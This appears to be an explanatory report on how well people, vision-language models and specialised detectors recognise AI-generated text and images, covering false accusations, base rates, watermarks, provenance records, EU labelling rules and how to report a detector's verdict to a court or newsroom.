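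Experience of reading for work doesn't seem to be enough to recognise machine-written text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Trainee teachers were 49.9% accurate on school essays, medical school admissions readers 56% on personal statements, and experienced surgeons 54% on full manuscripts of about 2,500 words. The surgeons had plenty of text to judge, so length doesn't help people who don't know what to look for.

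Only 2 of the 24 results for text were clearly above chance, but that count understates how well readers did. Ramos based each margin of error on the number of readers, however many texts each one judged. Two people who were 97% and 99% accurate in judging statements by physical therapy applicants therefore didn't count as clearly above chance. In another reviewed study, 85% of judgements about a chat partner were right when participants knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot, and 52% when they didn't.

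For some groups, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are known separately.

| Readers | Text | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 university lecturers | German academic writing | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
| Five admissions officers | Essays by applicants to a master's programme | 71% | 33% | 1.0 |
| Students, operating systems course | Feedback on their own work | 51% | 19% | 0.9 |
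| Students, second computer science course | Feedback on their own work | 35% | 29% | 0.2 |

The student figures come from *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), which suggests that short, formal comments from a human teacher can sound robotic.

In an experiment from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), the admissions officers each read up to 100 real essays and rated how likely each one was to be AI-written. Their rates in the table are calculated from the reported shares. Nobody knew for certain who had written the essays, so the "right" answers came from the detector GPTZero. It had flagged almost no essays from the years before ChatGPT, which suggests few false alarms, but it may have missed some AI-written essays.

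Officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected of AI use. For each step towards "very likely AI" on a six-point scale, the quality rating fell by about 0.1 points, or about half a point across the whole scale, after allowing for the essay's measured quality and GPTZero's result. GPTZero's result made no significant difference to the rating. On these figures, an applicant who didn't use AI but whose essay sounds like it would lose as much as one who did. However, suspicion may partly reflect weaknesses that the quality measure missed.

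Most of the texts in these experiments come from models that have since been replaced, and how well readers recognise text from the models of late 2026 is largely unknown. Software can still find clues in current text, though people may not be able to see them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, report that the best current models recognise about 97% of fully AI-written documents and almost never flag human-written ones.

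### Text with more than one author

Participants in most of these experiments judged whether a person or a machine wrote the text, but often both do. Desai and colleagues separate a text's ideas (what the writer decided to say) from its prose (the words used to say it). Each could come from a person or a machine, so a claimant's account of a broken phone could be produced in four ways.

| | A person wrote the prose | An AI wrote or revised the prose |
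|---|---|---|
| **A person's ideas** | The claimant describes the accident unaided | The claimant writes a rough account and a chatbot polishes it |
| **An AI's ideas** | A chatbot invents an accident and the claimant retells it | A chatbot invents the accident and writes it up |

An insurer cares about the bottom row, where both accounts are false. But the clues that frequent users mention most often, vocabulary and sentence structure, are features of the prose. A reader who relies on them could doubt an honest claimant who used a chatbot to tidy up their English and believe a dishonest one who retold an invented story in their own words.

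It is also unclear how much AI editing makes a text AI-written. In one collection that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest AI edits changed a median of 2% of the words, yet the researchers counted these texts as AI prose. The detector Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. A reader who gave the same answers on two tests could therefore have a different hit rate on each.

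Detectors can flag honest writers who use AI only for light editing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. AI had altered the wording, but humans had done the research and written the first draft. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that a label such as "98% AI-generated" could mean the chance that AI wrote the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. The difference matters because a teacher might punish a student for submitting an essay written by AI but allow some use of AI.

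Writers can also edit AI-assisted text to avoid suspicion. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared texts by writers who had been warned about AI detection with texts by writers who had not. They chose the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time, a small but statistically significant effect.

### Wrongful accusations

As with photos, how often readers are right when they suspect AI depends on the base rate, which here is the share of texts that are AI-written. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector on 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. If 10% of texts are AI-written, readers like the admissions officers would be right about a fifth of the time when they suspect a text, and readers like the five frequent users would be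 right about three quarters of the time.

The base rate of machine-written text varies greatly between sources. Pew Research Center put the share at over a third among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but says that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random sample. On .edu and .gov sites, the share was about 1% in 2026. The detector had already flagged about half a per cent of those pages in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a large part of that 1% may be false alarms. In 2025, 56% of the applicants that Isley and colleagues studied submitted at least one essay that GPTZero labelled AI-written.

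Popular clues, such as em dashes, are weak evidence that a particular writer used AI. In early 2026, recently published webpages averaged about 11 em dashes per 10,000 words, twice as many as in early 2023. But people have long used em dashes too, and one in a 900-word article would be about average.

Several literary prizes faced accusations of AI use in 2026. After Jamir Nazir's story "The Serpent in the Grove" won a regional Commonwealth Short Story Prize, readers pointed to its stylistic features and shared results from AI detectors. The organisers examined drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines, concluded that Nazir had not used AI, and later named the story the overall winner (Tashfia, 2026, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*).

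In October, *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", for which the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza had won the Caine Prize. The prize's organisers upheld the award after interviewing Kundizeza and analysing the drafts (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). The timestamps showed 27 hours of work on the story (NPR, 2026, *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*). Both prizes relied on evidence of how the author had worked, which a finished text doesn't contain. In a third case, the Prix Goncourt investigated a novel by Thélyson Orélien, who denied using AI, and dropped it from the longlist.

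All the accused authors were nonwhite, and NPR reports concerns about who decides which texts to check. Even if readers and detectors are equally accurate for everyone, checking one group's writing twice as often as another's will lead to twice as many false accusations against that group's honest writers.

Non-native English writers have had particular reason to worry about being wrongly flagged. *Who Wrote This?* recounts a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After AI revised the essays, the rate fell to 11.6%. Newer detectors seem to have largely fixed this problem. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram found no false alarms on non-native writing. Human editing can still change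 the result, though. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing, and found that some detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others a higher one.

It is less clear how often human readers wrongly suspect non-native writers of using AI. The readers tested by Jakesch and colleagues took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, which would make them more likely to suspect people still learning the language. The frequent users would be more likely to suspect non-native writers who had hired an editor, because they took faultless grammar as a sign of AI.

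## Giving a reviewer a detector's verdict

Detectors can classify both text and images, and they now classify some images more accurately than most people do. The weight a reviewer should give a detector's verdict depends on the detector, the kind of photo and what the reviewer had already concluded.

### Nineteen models and the portraits people had judged

In June and July 2026, Kim and colleagues tested 19 vision-language models (general-purpose AI models that accept images and text). Each model saw four labelled examples, as the human participants had, and then judged 198 portraits one at a time. For each portrait, it gave an answer, a confidence rating from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason.

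The best of the 14 models tested in June had a balanced accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Four weeks later, the researchers tested five newly released models, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 reached only 88.6%, because it classified 22.7% of the real portraits as synthetic. Higher-priced models were not reliably more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 64.0%, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.7%.

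People's criteria (c) were near zero, but the models' ranged from −1.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, which called 68% of real photos synthetic, to +1.45 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which missed 91% of the portraits made by ChatGPT-4o.

When the researchers repeated the test with different labelled examples, the average model also changed its answer at least once over six runs on about a quarter of the portraits. Claude Fable 5 was the most stable, changing on 11.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% accuracy over the five new runs but fell to 84.5% in one of them. Claude Fable 5 averaged 91.9%, so it called at most about 16% of real photos synthetic on average, fewer than in the main run. Some of the changes were random. When the researchers gave the older GPT-5.5 the same prompt twice, 9.1% of its answers changed, almost as many as with new examples (11.4%). A reviewer could therefore run a detector several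 times and treat a verdict that changes as weak evidence.

Confidence scores from the newer models were more useful. Most of the June models were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, and were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.5 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and for Claude Fable 5 the difference was 9.3 points.

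The models' stated reasons mostly matched their verdicts, whether or not the verdicts were correct. When a model mentioned overly smooth skin, it was right 24 percentage points more often than usual on synthetic portraits but 78 points less often on real ones, because it had usually answered "synthetic". The reason was still slightly informative, since "synthetic" verdicts that mentioned smooth skin were right 12 points more often than those that didn't. None of the models' reasons described the verdict as a guess, whereas about half of the human participants had cited intuition.

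Tan and colleagues found a similar problem when models judged evidence photos. For 96% of its "real" answers, GPT-5.1 gave a stock reason that would fit almost any photo, such as natural textures or a lack of AI artefacts. One synthetic picture showed burnt toast served with freshly diced tomatoes. A human participant rejected it because nobody would serve that meal, but all four models confidently labelled it real. A reviewer can use a model's reason to find a detail worth checking, but a fluent reason doesn't make the verdict more likely to be right.

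### What a flag means when synthetic photos are rare

A reviewer can't tell from balanced accuracy how often a flag is right. The table applies the rates from the portrait test to 10,000 photos, 100 of them synthetic.

| Viewer | Balanced accuracy | Synthetic photos flagged | Real photos flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 87 | 150 | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | 100 | 2,250 | 4% |
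| Average adult | 85% | 85 | 1,416 | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 18 | 150 | 11% |

Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest balanced accuracy of the 19 models, but its "synthetic" verdicts would be right more often than Claude Fable 5's because it rarely called a real photo synthetic. But it would miss 82 of the 100 synthetic photos. Claude Fable 5 is more useful for ruling out that a photo is synthetic, since its "real" verdicts were never wrong in the main run.

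The 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm among 66 real photos. The 95% interval for that false-alarm rate runs from about 0.3% to 8%, so the share of flags that are right could be from about 10% to 77%. In a small trial at its highest reasoning setting, the model raised no false alarms, but 66 photos are too few to show that its rate is near zero. An insurer would need to test a detector on thousands of its own real photos before relying on its flags.

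### Newer generators and processed photos

The synthetic portraits came from generators available in July 2025, and a model that does well on them may do badly on other images. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B had a balanced accuracy of 87.1% on the portraits but only 66% on the evidence photos in SLED-1400. The tests used different subjects and generators, and the model received labelled examples only in the portrait test, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

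The four models that Tan and colleagues tested classified none of the 200 real evidence photos as synthetic, but they missed many of the synthetic ones, especially those made by Gemini 3 Pro Image.

| Model | All synthetic photos caught | Gemini 3 Pro Image photos caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.8% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 32.2% | 1.5% |
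| Average | 44.1% | 5.9% |

If a photo has a 1% chance of having come from Gemini 3 Pro Image, an average model's "real" verdict lowers that chance only to about 0.94%. A flag is much stronger evidence, but a model that raised no false alarms in 200 photos could still have a false-alarm rate of almost 2%. At that rate, if 1 photo in 100 were synthetic, only about a quarter of Gemini 3 Flash's flags would be right.

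Tan and colleagues also tested three specialised detectors. The best caught 9.2% of the synthetic photos, and one caught none of the 1,200. These were fairly old tools, but newer ones also struggle with new generators. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent detectors that had been 91% to 98% accurate on older collections. They were 57% to 83% accurate on images from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. One wrongly flagged 80.6% of real photos of natural subjects, such as animals and interiors. The researchers had shrunk, recompressed and slightly blurred all the images, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

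Photos sent through apps often undergo this kind of processing. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on images altered in 35 ways, including repeated compression, blur and colour changes. On the hardest images, Qwen3-VL-235B's AUC fell from 0.734 before processing to 0.562 afterwards, not far above chance. After processing, the conventional detectors generally missed more synthetic images and called more real ones synthetic. The vision-language model in the error analysis missed fewer synthetic images but also called more real ones synthetic. An honest customer could therefore be suspected because a messaging app had compressed their photo.

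The choice of cut-off matters too. One detector usually scored images from a particular generator higher than real ones (AUC about 0.92), but at its default cut-off of 0.5 it caught only 35% of the synthetic images.

### Combining a person's verdict with a detector's

A detector that makes many mistakes can still help a reviewer who makes different ones. *Deepfake detection* (2020) reported that algorithms did poorly on some fake videos that people found very easy to spot.

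In SLED-1400, people's accuracy on an image correlated only weakly with any given model's (0.26 to 0.34), while the four models' accuracy correlated much more strongly with each other's (0.66 to 0.84). All four models missed the same 38.8% of synthetic images, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. Checking one model's verdict with a second model therefore adds less than checking it with a person.

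People and models also had trouble with different subjects. People did worst on receipts, while Gemini 3 Flash did best on them, at 90.0% accuracy. On 18.8% of all images, most people were right and most models wrong, and on 10.4% the reverse was true. On another 15.2%, both majorities were wrong, so combining their verdicts could not have given the right answer.

The likelihood ratios of two verdicts can be multiplied if the verdicts are independent, meaning that the detector is no more likely to miss the synthetic photos that the person misses, and no more likely to raise a false alarm on the real photos that the person calls synthetic. In the portrait test, adults called 84.7% of synthetic portraits and 14.3% of real ones synthetic, so the likelihood ratio is 5.9 for their "synthetic" verdict and 0.18 for their "real" verdict. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the ratios are about 58 and 0.13. The table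 starts from a 1% chance that a photo is synthetic.

| Person's verdict | GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the photo is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 340 | 77% |
| Real | Synthetic | 10 | 9% |
| Synthetic | Real | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Real | Real | 0.02 | 0.02% |

When the reviewer and the detector disagree, the detector's verdict counts for more because the detector has the stronger record on these portraits. The 77% is probably too high because the two verdicts are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, both people and GPT-5.6 Sol were worse at recognising portraits from ChatGPT-4o than those from Imagen 3, so their misses overlap.

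The low correlations in SLED-1400 don't rule out such an overlap, because they combine real and synthetic images. Multiplying the average miss rates of people and models suggests that both would miss about 20% of synthetic photos. But people and models both struggled most with Gemini 3 Pro Image and did well on images from Qwen-Image-Plus. Doing the calculation separately for each generator raises the estimate to about 26%.

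Even so, the models would have helped. If a reviewer with the participants' hit and false-alarm rates also treated every photo flagged by an average model as synthetic, the reviewer's hit rate would rise from 65% to about 74%, by the same calculation. The false-alarm rate would stay at 36%, because the models raised no false alarms in this test.

### What people do when they see the verdict

Reviewers look at the photo, see the detector's verdict and form an impression; they seldom multiply likelihood ratios. Groh and colleagues tested this in an experiment that *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) summarises. In it, 9,492 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, then saw a model's estimate and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 66% to 73%.

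The summary gives the model's accuracy as 65%, which would mean that people and the model did better together than either did alone. But *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was 78% accurate on the 54 videos in the experiment. The lower figure may come from a different set of videos. If 78% is the right comparison, people improved with the model's help but would have done better by copying its answers.

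Berger and colleagues reanalysed this experiment together with nine other datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, news headlines and fake hotel reviews. The AI was right in 77% of cases on average, and it disagreed with people's first answers in about a third.

| When the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | Switched to the right answer 34% of the time |
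| The AI was wrong | 13% | Kept their right answer 80% of the time |

In about 3 of every 100 cases, people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the AI gave them wrong advice. In about 7, they corrected a wrong answer after it gave them right advice. In another 14, they kept a wrong answer although the AI had given them the right one, so ignoring good advice led to far more errors than accepting bad advice.

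People may be especially reluctant to accept an accusation. Loconte and colleagues' participants resisted a lie detector's verdict mainly when it called someone a liar. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, found a similar difference with faces. They recruited 400 people and analysed data from 390, who judged real and synthetic faces with verdicts from two imaginary detectors. They told participants that one detector wrongly flagged 3% of real images and the other 30%, but both were right exactly half the time.

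Participants followed 67% to 74% of the "real" verdicts and 53% to 63% of the "synthetic" ones, depending on the detector and on whether they had read about the harms of deepfakes beforehand. This doesn't prove that they distrusted "synthetic" verdicts, because people often take synthetic faces of this kind for real without any advice. The verdicts do seem to have influenced participants, who on average answered "real" about 71% of the time when the detector did and about 42% of the time when it said "synthetic", although its verdicts contained no information. But the researchers didn't record what people thought before seeing the verdict, so the experiment can't show how many gave up a right answer.

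The stated false-alarm rate had mixed effects. Among people who had not read about harms, 59% followed a "synthetic" verdict from the detector with the 3% rate, and 53% followed one from the detector with the 30% rate. This difference is in a sensible direction but small, given that the second detector's false-alarm rate was ten times higher. Among those who had read about harms, more people followed the detector with the 30% rate (63%) than the one with the 3% rate (57%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that a sense of danger made people prefer an overcautious detector, but this is doubtful because the reading had not made participants rate the risk any higher.

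When judging text, people may be more willing to take advice from a machine than from another person. Fu and Hanaki (2026) report in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* that participants trying to spot AI-generated fake news relied more on ChatGPT than on other participants. Their performance improved when they relied on good advice, regardless of its source.

One way to avoid these problems is Berger and colleagues' "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten datasets, this was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The researchers simulated the procedure by pairing answers that people had given without AI, so nobody has yet shown that it works as well when the second person knows they are settling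 a dispute. It also takes more labour, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person.

The tree works badly when people can do little better than guess, as with images from the best generators. If a detector is right 90% of the time and both people are guessing, the tree is right only 70% of the time. An insurer would do better to settle disagreements about such images with evidence from outside the picture.

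### Provenance records, watermarks and labels

Information about where a file came from can help when nobody can tell by looking whether it is synthetic. A provenance record is a signed history attached to the file. The main standard, C2PA Content Credentials, can record which camera or program made an image and how it was later edited. The signature lets software check whether anyone has altered the file since it was signed. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to the image and matching software can find. A label such as "made with AI" is a notice to viewers, and may be based on a watermark, a provenance record, a detector's verdict or the uploader's statement.

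A valid record or a detected watermark can be much stronger evidence than a detector's verdict. But a camera's record doesn't show that the scene was genuine, since someone could photograph a synthetic picture on a screen. A watermark shows that a particular company's tool processed the image, but the user may only have used it to remove a stranger from the background of a real photo.

The absence of a watermark is much weaker evidence than its presence. Suppose 1 photo in 100 is synthetic, and the software finds a watermark in half of synthetic photos and in 1 in 10,000 real ones. Finding a watermark raises the chance that a photo is synthetic from 1% to 98%, while finding none lowers it only to 0.5%. If most fraudsters removed their watermarks, so that only a tenth of synthetic photos still had one, finding none would lower the chance only to 0.9%.

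Tan and colleagues explain why many synthetic images have no watermark. Some commercial generators don't add one, and people can run open models on their own computers without adding one. A fraudster can also use a second model to repaint the image slightly, which removes the watermark without visibly changing the picture.

A missing camera record is even weaker evidence that a photo is fake. If 5% of real photos and no synthetic ones had such a record, its absence would raise the chance that a photo is synthetic from 1% to only about 1.05%. Screenshots and many apps discard the record, so an insurer that treated a missing one as suspicious would mostly suspect honest customers.

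Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as AI-generated. The marking must be as effective and reliable as is technically feasible. Tools are exempt if they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to start on 2 August 2026.

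Organisations that use AI to create a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers objects, places and events as well as people, so it could include a picture of a damaged phone. Publishers must disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The disclosure duties do not apply to personal, non-professional use, so they probably don't cover a customer who fakes a photo for a claim, and such a customer would be unlikely to label it anyway.

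### What to report to a court or newsroom

Someone who receives only "the detector found this image to be 87% likely to be AI-generated" can't tell how strong the evidence is. A useful report would state:

- which detector and version the analyst used, on what date and with what settings, including the cut-off and any prompt or labelled examples;
- what file the analyst examined, and whether it was the original, a forwarded copy or a screenshot;
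- how many real and synthetic images of the same kind the detector had judged in tests, and how many of each it had called synthetic at that cut-off;
- which generators those tests covered, and whether the test images had been through similar processing;
- how many times the analyst ran the detector on this image, and every result;
- what checks for watermarks and provenance records found, including checks that found nothing;
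- what a human examiner concluded before seeing the detector's verdict.

In court, the report should give a likelihood ratio and leave the judge or jury to decide how likely the image is to be synthetic, because that also depends on testimony and other evidence. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol classified a disputed portrait as synthetic. The report could read: "In tests on similar portraits, the detector gave this result for 115 of 132 synthetic images and 1 of 66 real ones. The result is therefore about 58 times as probable if the portrait is synthetic as if it is real. Because the test produced only one false alarm, the true figure could be as low as 11 or higher than 300." If the disputed image were a photo of a phone, the report should state that the portrait test doesn't apply and give no ratio.

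A newsroom often has only hours to decide whether to publish an image, but it can look for more evidence in that time. The report it receives should therefore also cover who supplied the image, whether anyone has found an earlier copy, and what would settle the remaining doubt, such as the original file or a second photo of the same event. A "real" verdict needs the same details as a "synthetic" one, because some detectors miss most fakes from leading generators.
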